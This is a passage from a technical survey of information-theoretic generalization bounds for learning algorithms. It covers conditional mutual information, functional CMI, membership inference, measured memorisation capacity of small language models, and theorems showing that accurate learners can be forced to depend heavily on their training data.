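Steinke and Zakynthinou improve on this by calculating the probability of each cut-off. The smallest positive candidate is the cut-off if it is in the training set, which happens half the time. The probability is usually 1/4 for the second smallest, 1/8 for the third, and so on, but the sequence stops early if two of these candidates form a pair, because one of them must be in the training set. The entropy of such a distribution is always below 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, so the bound falls to 0.053 for 1,000 examples.

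That is still about 50 times the true gap of 0.001. Most of the excess comes from the square root. For learners that make no training errors, Steinke and Zakynthinou proved that the expected population error is at most CMI/(n log 2). This gives 0.002, about twice the true gap.

### CMI for any class of finite VC dimension

The same reasoning extends to every class of VC dimension d. Steinke and Zakynthinou rank all the classifiers in the class before seeing any data. Their algorithm finds the classifiers with the fewest training errors and returns the one with the highest rank. If two classifiers label all 2n candidates identically, they make the same training errors, so the algorithm can return only the higher-ranked one. The number of classifiers it might return is therefore no greater than the number of ways the class can label 2n points. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma this is at most e²nᵈ,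 and so

CMI ≤ d log n + 2

For d = 10 and n = 10,000, this is 94 nats, and the expected gap is at most 0.137. Sutherland's bound is 0.126, so the CMI bound is slightly looser here than the older theory's. Its advantage is that the actual CMI may be much smaller than 94 nats for a particular algorithm and population, as in the parity problem, where it falls towards zero as the training set grows.

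The result holds for some, but not all, algorithms that minimize training error. Any cut-off between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one fits the data, so an algorithm could choose one whose later binary digits encode the entire training set. Its CMI would then be close to n bits, the maximum, and the bound on the gap would exceed 1. Yet the classifier would behave almost exactly like an ordinary threshold, with a gap that shrinks as the training set grows.

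This algorithm is artificial, but it shows that the dependence of the weights on the data does not always measure overfitting. The gap depends on how the data's influence on the weights affects predictions. Haghifam and colleagues proved that if CMI is computed from the classifier's losses instead of its weights, it is at most d log 6n for every algorithm that stays within the class.

### The logarithmic factor

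The best VC bounds on the gap are of order √(d/n), with no log n factor. Steinke and Zakynthinou believed the log n factor in their CMI bound was also unnecessary. They conjectured that every class of VC dimension d has a proper learner with low training error and CMI of order d.

*On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes* (Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) refuted the conjecture for problems in which some classifier in the class makes no errors. If every class had a proper learner whose CMI stayed below a limit that depends only on d, that learner's expected error would shrink in proportion to 1/n, and it would need a number of examples proportional to 1/ε to reach an error of ε. But Bousquet and colleagues had already found classes for which every proper learner needs at least of order (d/ε) log(1/ε) examples, which is more than the conjecture allows when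 ε is small enough. The obstacle is therefore the requirement that the learner return a member of the class, and a different way of proving the bound would not remove it.

Haghifam and colleagues showed in a 2021 paper that the logarithm does disappear for some important learners, including the support vector machine, which separates two classes of points by a flat boundary with the widest possible margin on either side. The class of flat boundaries in k − 1 dimensions has VC dimension k, and at most k training examples, called support vectors, determine the boundary the machine chooses. Removing any other example does not move it.

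Now consider one pair of candidates, together with the other n − 1 training examples. If neither candidate would be a support vector when both were present, the algorithm returns the same boundary whichever one it receives, and the coin for that pair stays hidden. All n + 1 examples are equally likely to be support vectors, so the chance that at least one of the two candidates is a support vector is at most 2k/n. Adding this up over n coins gives

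CMI ≤ 2k log 2

For k = 10, this bound is 13.9 nats for any number of examples, compared with 94 nats from the general bound at n = 10,000. If a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, the expected error at that n is at most 0.002 (20/10,000). This is the best possible result for such boundaries, up to a constant factor. The argument also applies to the learner that returns its smallest positive example, for which k = 1.

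Haghifam and colleagues also bounded CMI using the star number of a class, which is the size of the largest set of points with a labelling the class can produce from which flipping any single label gives another labelling the class can produce. Thresholds have star number 2, because two neighbouring points labelled 0 and 1 can become 1 and 1, or 0 and 0, but three points never allow all the flips. If a class has a finite star number s and the training set has at least s examples, CMI is at most 2s log 2 for any consistent proper learner whose choice depends only on which classifiers fit the data. The threshold algorithm that hides its training set in the digits does not meet this condition, because its choice depends on the data themselves.

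When no classifier in the class is perfect, chaining removes the logarithm. Chaining replaces the classifier with a series of increasingly fine approximations and bounds the information in each step separately. Haghifam and colleagues report that Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues combined chaining with CMI in 2020 and recovered a bound of order √(d/n) on the expected gap.

*On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) refines CMI by varying the number of ghosts, m. The training set is n examples chosen at random from n + m candidates. Setting m = 1 gives an earlier "leave-one-out" bound. As m grows, CMI approaches I(W;S), at least when the number of possible models is finite, and the bound becomes Xu and Raginsky's.

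The choice of m can matter a lot. In one of their examples, the algorithm estimates the average of n tosses of a biased coin, and the loss is the squared distance between the estimate and a toss. If the coin comes up heads 40% of the time, the true gap is 0.48/n. The leave-one-out bound settles near 0.58 as n grows, while bounds with many ghosts are much tighter. Even a version that treats each training example and its ghost separately shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so it becomes looser relative to the true gap as n grows.

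### Guarantees for a single training run

VC dimension has one clear advantage over both kinds of information. If β is the allowed chance of failure, the number of examples that a VC bound requires grows only with log(1/β), whereas Xu and Raginsky's bound for a single run requires a number proportional to 1/β. Bassily and colleagues proved that no general bound based on I(W;S) alone can avoid this 1/β dependence.

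The counterexample is a problem in which every label is 1. The algorithm has a long list of classifiers, each of which is right on half of the possible inputs and wrong on the other half. If all the training inputs fall in the half where one of these classifiers is right, the algorithm returns that classifier. Otherwise it returns the classifier that always answers 1. The list's length is set so that the algorithm returns a half-wrong classifier with probability between 1/n and 4/n.

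The algorithm never makes a training error, but in the bad case its population error is one half. Identifying a classifier on the list takes about n bits, since the list has on the order of 2ⁿ/n entries. Those bits are needed in only a few runs out of every n, so the average information is at most a constant number of bits. I(W;S) is an average, so it can be small even if a few runs overfit badly. Steinke and Zakynthinou point out the same limitation for CMI, which cannot guarantee a failure probability below CMI/n.

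Repetition largely solves the problem in practice. Bassily and colleagues analyse an algorithm that trains several classifiers on separate parts of the data and keeps the one with the lowest error on further examples. The number of classifiers it needs grows only with log(1/β), and the total information grows at roughly the same rate.

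## How the dependence is measured in trained networks

Mathematicians can work out I(W;S) by hand for thresholds and parities, but not for a realistic neural network. Nadjahi, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks*, point out that each observation of how the weights vary with the training set requires a complete training run, and that the number of observations needed generally grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also cite McAllester and Stratos, who proved that finite data severely limit any estimate of mutual information when the true value is large, for example hundreds of bits.

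Even an exact value would often be useless, because I(W;S) is infinite for deterministic training on continuous data. Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, note that it stays infinite in their experiments even when the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, varies. In practice the value is finite because computers store numbers to limited precision. But if training is deterministic and every training set leads to different weights, I(W;S) equals the entropy of the training set, whether or not the network generalizes.

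CMI has a similar problem. If each outcome of the n coin tosses leads to different weights, CMI reaches its maximum of n bits, and the bound on the gap is 1.18 for every such network. Researchers have therefore looked for computable substitutes that still distinguish networks that overfit from those that do not.

### Noise on the trained weights

One approach measures how precisely the weights have to be specified. If a network works equally well whether a weight is 0.3 or 0.7, that weight need not carry much information about the training set. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2018) uses this idea to define a measure of the information in the weights.

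A simple version of the procedure adds normal noise with variance σ² to each trained weight w. It then computes the KL divergence between the resulting distribution and a prior, a distribution over weights fixed before training, such as a normal distribution with mean zero and variance λ². Averaged over training sets, this divergence is at least as large as the mutual information, so it gives a bound on the generalization gap of the noisy network. The bound does not cover the network without noise, whose mutual information with the training set may still be infinite.

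More noise lowers the divergence but damages the fit. The best compromise minimizes

(training loss of the noisy network, summed over examples) + β · (divergence)

where β sets the price of information. Let h be the curvature of the training loss in the direction of one weight, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from its trained value. If the weights do not interact, the best noise variance is

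σ² = β / (h + β/λ²)

and the weight contributes ½(log r + 1/r − 1) + w²/(2λ²) nats, where r = 1 + λ²h/β. With λ and β both equal to 1, the first part is zero for a weight with no curvature, 1.8 nats for a curvature of 100 and 4.1 nats for a curvature of 10,000. Flat minima of the loss therefore contain less information than sharp ones.

Fisher information measures how strongly the network's predicted label probabilities respond to a small change in the weights. For the usual cross-entropy loss, it nearly equals the curvature when the predicted probabilities match the data well. It is easier to compute because it needs only first derivatives, so researchers often use it instead of the curvature.

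Achille and Soatto used their measure to compare real labels with random ones on CIFAR-10. With ten equally likely labels, memorizing one random label lowers the loss by log 10, or 2.3 nats, and requires at least 2.3 nats of information in the weights, so it is worthwhile only if β is below 1. As the theory predicts, networks fitted random labels at low β and abruptly stopped near β = 1. The information needed to fit random labels grew in proportion to the number of examples. With real labels it levelled off, because one pattern can lower the loss on thousands of images. When Achille and Soatto randomized a larger share of the labels, the information rose, and for entirely random labels the increase was roughly 2.3 nats per example.

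This is good evidence that the measure separates memorization from learning, at least in extreme cases. *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (Harutyunyan, 2023) adds evidence from an intervention. With 80% label noise, networks tended to memorize the wrong labels even when trained with dropout or weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Harutyunyan developed a training method that limits the information about label noise in the weights, partly by using gradients predicted without the labels. This method avoided the memorization and improved accuracy on new data.

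The measure needs only one trained network, but its value depends on the choice of prior and on β. It can also change when the classifier's predictions do not. Many networks use units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. Multiplying all weights and offsets that feed into a layer of such units by 10, and dividing the outgoing weights by 10, leaves every prediction the same but generally changes the divergence from a fixed prior. The absolute number of nats therefore means little, and comparisons are fair only between networks measured in the same way.

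### Training in a random subspace

Nadjahi and colleagues made the problem smaller by restricting the training itself. Before training a network with D weights, they choose a random d-dimensional subspace Θ of the space of weights, with d much smaller than D. The training algorithm can only move within this subspace, so it adjusts d numbers, W′, instead of D weights. For errors between 0 and 1, the bound becomes

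|E[gap]| ≤ E √( I(W′;S) / (2n) )

where the information is computed separately for each subspace and the outer average is over subspaces. The quantity is closely related to sliced mutual information, which averages the mutual information over random low-dimensional projections of the variables.

For small problems, Nadjahi and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate I(W′;S). For image classifiers, d was still too large to get an accurate estimate with a reasonable amount of computation, so they also rounded each number in W′ to one of a few levels. The number of bits needed to write down the rounded values is an upper limit on their mutual information with S.

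Suppose that d is 1,000 and the numbers are spread equally over eight levels. Each number takes 3 bits, and their formula adds 210 bits for describing the code, which makes 3,210 bits, or 2,225 nats. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the bound on the gap would then be 0.14. Rounding would not be enough without the subspace, because their MNIST network had 199,210 weights, and even one bit per weight would give a bound of 1.07.

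The method gave bounds below 1 for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Smaller subspaces lowered both the gap and the bound, but when d was too small, the network fitted the data poorly and its error on new images rose. Nadjahi and colleagues also proved a version for weights that lie near the subspace but not exactly in it, with a penalty for their distance from it. They acknowledge that their bounds are looser than those of some other methods. The main result applies to networks trained in an unusual way, so it gives little direct information about how much an ordinary network depends on its data.

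### Predictions and losses instead of weights

Weights can store information that has no effect on predictions, as when a threshold's digits encode the training set, so Harutyunyan and colleagues applied CMI to the predictions. They train the network on one member of each pair, chosen by coin toss, and record its predictions on both. They repeat this with the same pairs and new coin tosses to estimate how strongly each pair of predictions depends on its coin toss. With two possible labels, a pair of predictions has only four possible values, so this dependence is far easier to estimate than one involving the weights.

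The resulting quantity is called functional CMI, or f-CMI. If Fᵢ is the pair of predictions on pair i and Uᵢ is its coin, the bound is

|E[gap]| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ E √( 2 I(Fᵢ;Uᵢ) )

where the information is computed for fixed pairs and the average is over draws of the pairs. It is finite even for deterministic training. Harutyunyan and colleagues also proved that considering one pair at a time, which is the easiest version to compute, gives the tightest bound of this kind.

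Both predictions in a pair are necessary. A network that memorized its training examples and gave one fixed answer to everything else would have a large gap, but its predictions on the unused examples would reveal nothing because they would never change. Predictions on the training examples alone would reveal too much, since comparing them with the known labels can show which examples the algorithm used.

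In the first experiment, Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a network with about 200,000 weights to distinguish the digits 4 and 9 in MNIST, with a fixed seed. The bound was informative with only 75 training examples. Widening the network to about 3 million weights hardly changed the results, and with 4,000 examples the bound closely followed a gap of about 1%. On CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned ResNet-50, a larger network pretrained on another image collection. The bound was about three times the gap throughout. With 20,000 examples, the gap was 5% and the bound was 16%.

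Bounds based on weights are much looser on the same task. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with noise added at every step and compared the f-CMI bound with an earlier weight-based bound that Negrea and colleagues designed for such training. After one pass through the data, the generalization gap was about 0.02, the f-CMI bound about 0.1 and the earlier bound about 0.45.

On the two-digit task with added noise, however, the earlier bound was better for the first 12 passes. The f-CMI bound was large early in training, when the gap was extremely small. Predictions, like weights, can therefore depend on the training set with almost no overfitting.

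As with the original CMI bound, part of the excess comes from the square root. Suppose a network makes no training errors and has an error of 5% on new examples, so the gap is 0.05. If 5% of the pairs always reveal their coin and the others never do, the bound is 0.059. If instead every pair reveals its coin in 5% of training runs, the bound is 0.26.

Later work reduced the excess by discarding more of the information that does not affect the gap. Hellström and Durisi (2022) replaced the predictions with the losses, which for classification errors show only whether each answer was right. Wang and Mao (2023) kept only the difference between the two losses in a pair, which treats two right answers the same as two wrong ones. By the data-processing inequality, neither step can increase the information, because each quantity is calculated from the previous one. Lu and colleagues place a version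 based on binarized losses, which take only two values, among the tightest of these bounds.

Wang and Mao (2024), in *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information*, also tightened the formula itself. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the losses in pair i, and Gᵢ the loss on the unused example minus the loss on the training example. Their bound is

|E[gap]| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √( 2 (E[Δᵢ²] + |E[Gᵢ]|) I(Δᵢ;Uᵢ) )

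The factor in front of the information is small when the two losses rarely differ, whereas older bounds use a constant. In the example where every pair reveals its coin in 5% of the runs, using this factor instead of the constant lowers the bound from 0.26 to 0.083. For a network with no training errors, the square root is unnecessary, and the average information in bits exactly equals the gap, which is 0.05 in this example.

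Wang and Mao tested several generalization bounds on the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 tasks that Harutyunyan and colleagues used. On all but the simplest tasks, the tightest bounds measured the difference between distributions with the squared Hellinger distance instead of the KL divergence. This suggests that mutual information is not always the best measure of the dependence that matters for generalization.

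Lu and colleagues describe the version with binarized losses as an exact characterization of the gap. Such a result is possible when each loss is 0 or 1, because the information and the average error together determine the size of the gap. The information alone doesn't determine it. For example, a network with errors of 0% on training examples and 10% on new ones has the same gap as one with 45% and 55%, but knowing whether the answer to an example was right gives 0.052 bits about whether it was in the training set for the first network and 0.007 bits for the second.

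An exact result of this kind has the same weakness as Peng and colleagues' bound for ordinary gradient descent. Calculating the information requires the losses on training examples and on unused examples, and the difference between their averages already estimates the gap. Nadjahi and colleagues similarly object to the whole CMI approach because the extra examples it requires could be used directly to estimate the test error better. They add that f-CMI does not help practitioners choose a network's architecture. The close agreement between these bounds and the observed gaps is therefore strong evidence for the mathematics but weaker evidence that dependence on the training set explains overfitting.

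### Membership inference

A simple membership inference attack classifies an example as a training example if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, because models usually have lower losses on their training examples. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, measure success by the attacker's advantage, which is the share of training examples the attack correctly identifies minus the share of other examples it wrongly flags. Random guessing has an advantage of zero.

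A successful attack proves that the model depends on its training set. If half of the candidates were used for training and the attacker guesses correctly with probability q, the model must carry on average at least

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits about the membership of each example. An advantage of 15% corresponds to q = 0.575 and at least 0.016 bits. When independent coin tosses choose the training set, these amounts add up, so the CMI for 10,000 training examples would be at least 160 bits. This is only a lower limit, because a better attack might reveal more.

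Overfitting makes an attack easy. An attacker who guesses "yes" whenever the model classifies an example correctly has an advantage exactly equal to the generalization gap. Attacks that use the loss can do better, since a model may be more confident about its training examples even where it is right about both kinds. Khalil and colleagues compared several ways of training one network on CIFAR-10:

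| Training method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Attacker's advantage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.97 | 87.91 | 12.06 | 22.07 |
| Label smoothing | 99.99 | 86.47 | 13.52 | 37.04 |
| Weight penalty and 25% dropout | 99.85 | 91.78 | 8.07 | 15.44 |
| Weight penalty and 50% dropout | 91.97 | 84.89 | 7.08 | 7.52 |
| Strong weight penalty | 60.35 | 59.71 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
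| Differential privacy | 59.51 | 59.55 | −0.04 | 0.53 |

Label smoothing trains the network to give a little probability to the wrong labels. It raised the accuracy gap by only 1.5 points over standard training, but it raised the attacker's advantage by 15 points. The two models trained with dropout had similar gaps, yet the attacker's advantage was twice as large against one as against the other. The accuracy gap therefore does not determine how much a model reveals about its training set.

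Khalil and colleagues go further and conclude that attacks succeed on models that do not overfit. Their main example is the model with 25% dropout, which had the best test accuracy. But its generalization gap was still 8 points, so it did overfit in the sense used by the generalization bounds. The attacker's advantage nearly disappeared when the gap did. The last two values in the table are small enough to be due to chance, because the advantage is calculated at the threshold that makes it largest.

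The study gives better evidence that the dependence is uneven, so an average over all examples can hide strong dependence on a few of them. Khalil and colleagues looked at the training examples that the attack could still identify in the 25% dropout model when the attack wrongly flagged only 1% of other images. These were mostly unusual members of their class, such as a cat behind a red net, and the network often based its answer on irrelevant details, such as the net.

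### Stored bits

A more direct approach is to count how many bits of its training data a model has stored. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) did this for small language models, which learn to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a sequence. They trained the models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so there was no general pattern to learn. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence contains 704 bits.

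If a model gives a sequence probability p, anyone who has the model can encode the sequence in about −log₂ p bits. The saving, compared with the 704 bits needed without the model, is the amount of information the model has stored about that sequence. The total saving across a dataset's sequences, averaged over many random datasets, is a lower bound on I(W;S), because a better code might make more use of the weights.

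As Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset, the total information stored rose and then levelled off at a capacity roughly proportional to the number of parameters, which they summarize as about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 bits with 32-bit ones, so doubling the precision added little capacity. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences.

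Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. They used a similar type of network, a transformer, but the experiments differed in several ways:

- Morris and colleagues counted every token in a sequence. Song and Ye gave their models four random tokens as input and counted only the information in one random label, about 6.8 bits per example. A model may have to use part of its capacity to tell the inputs apart, and that part does not count.
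- Song and Ye used dropout and strong weight decay, both of which discourage memorization.
- Their models trained for at most about 95,000 steps on the largest dataset, compared with a million steps for Morris and colleagues.
- Their models had between about 5,500 and 21,000 parameters, whereas those of Morris and colleagues had between 100,000 and 20 million.

Neither study shows how much each difference contributed. Song and Ye describe their figure as the storage achieved under one training procedure, not an upper limit for the architecture, and Morris and colleagues call theirs a lower bound on capacity. The number of bits per parameter is therefore not a fixed property of neural networks.

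For real text, Morris and colleagues had to separate memorization from general knowledge of the language, so they counted only the reduction in encoding length beyond what a reference model trained on much more text could achieve. A model mostly memorized a dataset small enough to fit within its capacity. As the dataset grew beyond that capacity, the model memorized less about each sequence and predicted new text better.

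Membership inference became harder in the same way. An attack on a model with 1.56 billion parameters scored 0.96 when the model was trained on 19 million sequences and 0.55 when it was trained on 171 million. On this scale, 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 297 bits per sequence in the first case and 33 in the second. Morris and colleagues infer that this kind of attack should fail on the average training example of a modern language model, because the training set is so large.

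Capacity is only a limit on what a network can store. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so memorizing random labels for all of them takes 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. About 46,000 parameters would be enough by Morris and colleagues' capacity figure, and about 212,000 by Song and Ye's. The network in Khalil and colleagues' table has about 770,000 parameters, so it could store the random labels by either figure, but this does not show how much it stores when the labels are real.

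With real labels, a network can store much less and still make no training errors. Suppose it has learned a general rule that is right for 92% of images, both in the training set and outside it. It then only has to memorize the exceptions in the training set. Specifying those images and their correct labels takes at most about 33,000 bits, a fifth of the amount for random labels. The rule itself may add little to I(W;S), because other training sets would produce nearly the same one.

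Song and Ye observed directly that spare capacity can go unused. They trained transformers to divide whole numbers modulo a prime, using half of all possible problems as training examples. Some networks had more than enough estimated capacity to memorize every training answer, yet learned to solve new problems without doing so first. Only larger networks reached near-perfect training accuracy first and solved new problems later. Across ten primes, the network size at which this delay began correlated strongly with the size at which networks could memorize random labels as fast as they could learn division, though it was about a third smaller. Whether these networks memorized their data thus depended on how fast they could memorize as well as how much.

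## The case against: accurate models can be forced to depend on their data

Several theorems describe problems in which every accurate learner must depend heavily on its training set, so a high I(W;S) does not necessarily mean that something has gone wrong. In some of these problems the generalization gap is tiny, so I(W;S) does not measure overfitting. In others the gap is large, but closing it would make the classifier worse.

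### Rare subpopulations

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, observes that most categories contain many subpopulations, many of them rare. Photographs of birds, for example, cover many species, angles and backgrounds. A training set therefore contains many singletons, each the only example of its subpopulation. Feldman assumes that the learner cannot infer a singleton's label from the other examples, so it must memorize the label or guess.

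Memorizing a singleton helps if its subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the population, because new members will turn up, but it is almost no help if the singleton is an outlier and similar examples will hardly ever appear again. A learner cannot distinguish these cases from a single example, so it has to memorize the outliers too to get the benefit.

Feldman calculates how much the error rises when a learner ignores singletons, which are examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation. The calculation uses n = 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one the learner gets wrong adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error. With ten equally common labels, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and ignoring the singletons raises it by about 7 percentage points.

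Feldman measures how much a learner memorizes an example's label by how much including the example in the training set raises the chance that the model predicts that label. Averaged over examples and training sets, this quantity equals the expected generalization gap. In the example, the best learner makes no training errors and gets about 15% of new examples wrong, a gap of about 15 points. The learner that ignores singletons has a gap of only 7 points, but it is the worse classifier because it gets about 15% of its training examples and 22% of new ones wrong. Memorization and the gap therefore remain linked in Feldman's argument, which shows that achieving a low error can require a large gap.

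Evidence from real networks is consistent with this. Feldman cites networks trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the model. These networks reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7% on photographed house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same networks trained without privacy. Private training could also hurt accuracy in other ways, so a later experiment by Feldman and Zhang is more direct evidence. Removing memorized examples from the training set lowered accuracy on new data, and some of these examples mattered mainly for visually similar test images. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that research on memorization often treats unusual but valid examples and noisy ones alike. A method that could tell them apart would need to memorize less.

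### Irrelevant details

Feldman's learner has to memorize labels. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes problems in which a learner also has to memorize most of the input, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one of these problems, each input is a string of d bits that belongs to one of many clusters. A cluster fixes the bits at a few positions, and the rest are random. Suppose d is 10,000, a cluster fixes 500 positions, and the learner has one example from it. A new member of the cluster matches this example at all 500 fixed positions and about half of the others, or 5,250 positions on average. An unrelated string matches it at 5,000 positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. A learner that stores the whole example can therefore recognize new members with an error of about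 0.6%.

The learner needs only the 500 fixed bits, but it cannot identify them from one example. If it stores 1,000 positions chosen at random, only about 50 are fixed. The expected numbers of matches are then 525 and 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, and the error rises to about 21%. To stay accurate, the learner has to keep a large part of the example, nearly all of it irrelevant.

Brown and colleagues proved that when a constant fraction of the examples are singletons, any learner with nearly optimal error carries information of order nd bits about its training set. This counts only information that someone who already knew the population would lack. In a related problem, predicting the next symbol in a sequence, the model must encode a constant fraction of the training examples almost completely. They also trained logistic regression and neural networks on artificial data of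 the cluster type, and simple attacks that only queried the trained classifiers recovered singletons very successfully.

The Xu–Raginsky bound for such a learner is at least of order √d, but the gap cannot exceed 1, however many irrelevant bits the inputs contain. The proofs assume that the clusters are independent, which is unrealistic for language and images. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions to hold without this assumption if the learner cannot tell useful details from useless ones.

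Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, measured how much the need to memorize falls as the amount of data grows. In the bit-string problem, two examples from the same cluster rule out every position where they differ, and the information required falls roughly by a factor of four with each further example.

They also analysed a classification problem with real-valued inputs. Positive examples are scattered around an unknown centre, negative ones around the origin, and corresponding coordinates of two positive examples have a weak correlation, λ². With 10,000 coordinates and λ² = 0.047, one positive training example is enough for an error of about 1%. The classifier multiplies each coordinate of that example by the same coordinate of the new input and adds up the products. The sum is about 470 for a positive input and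 0 for a negative one, with a standard deviation of about 100 in both cases.

To be this accurate, a classifier must carry at least 4.5 nats of information about a new positive example. It can only get this from the training example, and the weak correlation makes the exchange very inefficient. A result called a strong data-processing inequality limits what the classifier carries about the new example to a fraction λ⁴, or 0.22%, of what it carries about the training example. After subtracting what the classifier may legitimately know about the cluster's centre, Feldman and colleagues obtain

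I(W;S) ≥ 4.5 (1 − λ²) / (λ⁴ n)

for n positive examples and an error of at most 1%. This is about 1,900 nats for one example and 190 for ten. With one example, the Xu–Raginsky bound on the gap is therefore at least 31, although the classifier is wrong on only 1% of new inputs.

With more than about 31 examples, the theorem no longer forces the bound above 1. A simple learner comes close to the minimum information by averaging the examples and keeping only some of the coordinates. But if the population has many rare clusters, a larger training set brings new clusters with only one or two examples each. Feldman and colleagues proved that these clusters contribute the most to the information the model must carry.

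### Convex optimization

The other main group of results concerns stochastic convex optimization. The learner chooses a vector w of d weights, usually of length at most 1, and the loss on each example is a convex function of w with a fixed limit on its slope. The learner aims to get within ε of the lowest possible population loss. Livni (2023) points out in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* that this setting resembles modern networks in one important respect. To avoid overfitting, some learners that fit their training data well need more examples as d grows, but suitable versions of gradient descent need only order 1/ε² examples, whatever d is.

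An explanation of gradient descent's success should therefore not depend on d. Livni proved that for every accurate learner there is a population on which I(W;S) grows in proportion to d if the number of examples stays fixed. The per-example bound of Bu and colleagues has the same problem. The loss in the proof is just the squared distance between w and a data point, and for this loss the gap is at most of order 1/√n for every learner.

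The proof uses fingerprinting, a technique from privacy research. The learner must estimate the population mean from the training points alone. An estimate that is accurate whatever the mean is must correlate with those points' chance deviations from it. Adding noise to the weights does not remove this dependence, because noise strong enough to hide the deviations also makes the estimate inaccurate.

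Livni's result left open whether learners need to memorize more than one example, since a single example can contain on the order of d bits. Each example contributes at most 1 bit to CMI, so a large CMI requires information about many examples. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that CMI must be at least of order 1/ε², or 1/ε if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The best learners need training sets of the same order. Such a learner therefore reveals a constant fraction of its training set, and the CMI bound on its gap does not shrink as the training set grows.

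Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, had already found this kind of failure for gradient descent. None of the information bounds they tested, including PAC-Bayesian bounds and bounds that use only the losses, gave the known rate. Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights did not fix this. Voitovych and colleagues (2025), in *On Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that an observer who knows the population mean can identify a constant fraction of the training points from the model while rarely misidentifying a fresh point as a training point.

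Apart from the result for gradient descent, these theorems concern the weights. In *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, Yueksel proved a similar result for losses, covering a large class of linear predictors. Even the differences between the two losses in each pair, which carry the least information of the standard CMI measures, must reveal on the order of n bits in total. The result requires a smooth, convex loss with a nonzero slope at zero, such as the logistic loss, and any regularizer must meet a growth condition. It applies when the training set is about as small as it can be while still reaching the desired accuracy.

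| Result | Learners | What they must reveal on some population | Dimension d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livni | All that are accurate on average | I(W;S) proportional to d at fixed n | Any, but the result matters when d is far above n |
| Haghifam and colleagues | Gradient descent | Too much, through weights or losses, for the bounds to give the known rate | 2n² |
| Attias and colleagues | All that are accurate with high probability | CMI of order n in the weights | At least of order n² log n |
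| Voitovych and colleagues | All with excess loss of order 1/√n | The membership of a constant fraction of training points | At least of order n |
| Yueksel | All that keep w within the unit ball and are accurate on every population in a family | Order n bits in the loss differences | At least of order n |

### The mean of n points

Yueksel's simplest example is a learner that returns the mean of its training points. Each point has d coordinates, each equal to 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so every point has length 1. The loss of the mean W on a point z is ½‖W − z‖². The zero vector minimizes the population loss, and the expected population loss of W is only 1/(2n) above that minimum.

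Take one pair, consisting of a training point Z and an unused point Z′. Because both have length 1, the difference between their losses is

loss on Z′ − loss on Z = W·Z − W·Z′

Z is one of the n points in the mean, so it contributes Z·Z/n = 1/n to the first product. The other terms in both products come from independent points and average zero. The difference between the products therefore averages 1/n, which is the generalization gap, with a standard deviation of about √(2/(nd)).

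How well an observer can tell which point the learner used depends on the ratio √(d/(2n)) between the 1/n gap and the noise. In low dimensions the noise hides the gap. As d grows, independent points become closer to perpendicular, so their inner products shrink and the gap becomes easier to detect, even though it is still 1/n.

When n and d are both 1,000, the gap is 0.001 and the noise is about 0.0014. An observer who guesses that the point with the lower loss was in the training set is right about 76% of the time, and the loss difference carries about 0.29 bits, or 0.20 nats, of information about the hidden coin. Since the loss lies between 0 and 2, the usual bound on the gap is 2√(2 × 0.20), or about 1.27, which is more than 1,000 times the actual gap. If n and d grow together, the gap shrinks towards zero but the bound stays the same.

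Yueksel estimated the information for this learner and for a logistic version, with d = 64n, n between 50 and 3,000, and population means close to zero. Each pair revealed about 0.9 bits in every run. The usual bound for the mean was between 128 and 6,290 times the gap.

### How far these results reach

The convex-optimization results require many dimensions. Yueksel proved that the dimension d must be at least of order n/log n, because in lower dimensions a learner can round its weights and carry less information without losing much accuracy. This condition is plausible for neural networks, many of which have more weights than examples. But the theorems use specially constructed populations, such as points with independent coordinates, and losses that are convex in the weights, unlike the loss of a deep network. They also concern the worst population in a family, since a learner designed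 for a single known population could ignore its data. None of them shows that an accurate image classifier must have a high CMI.

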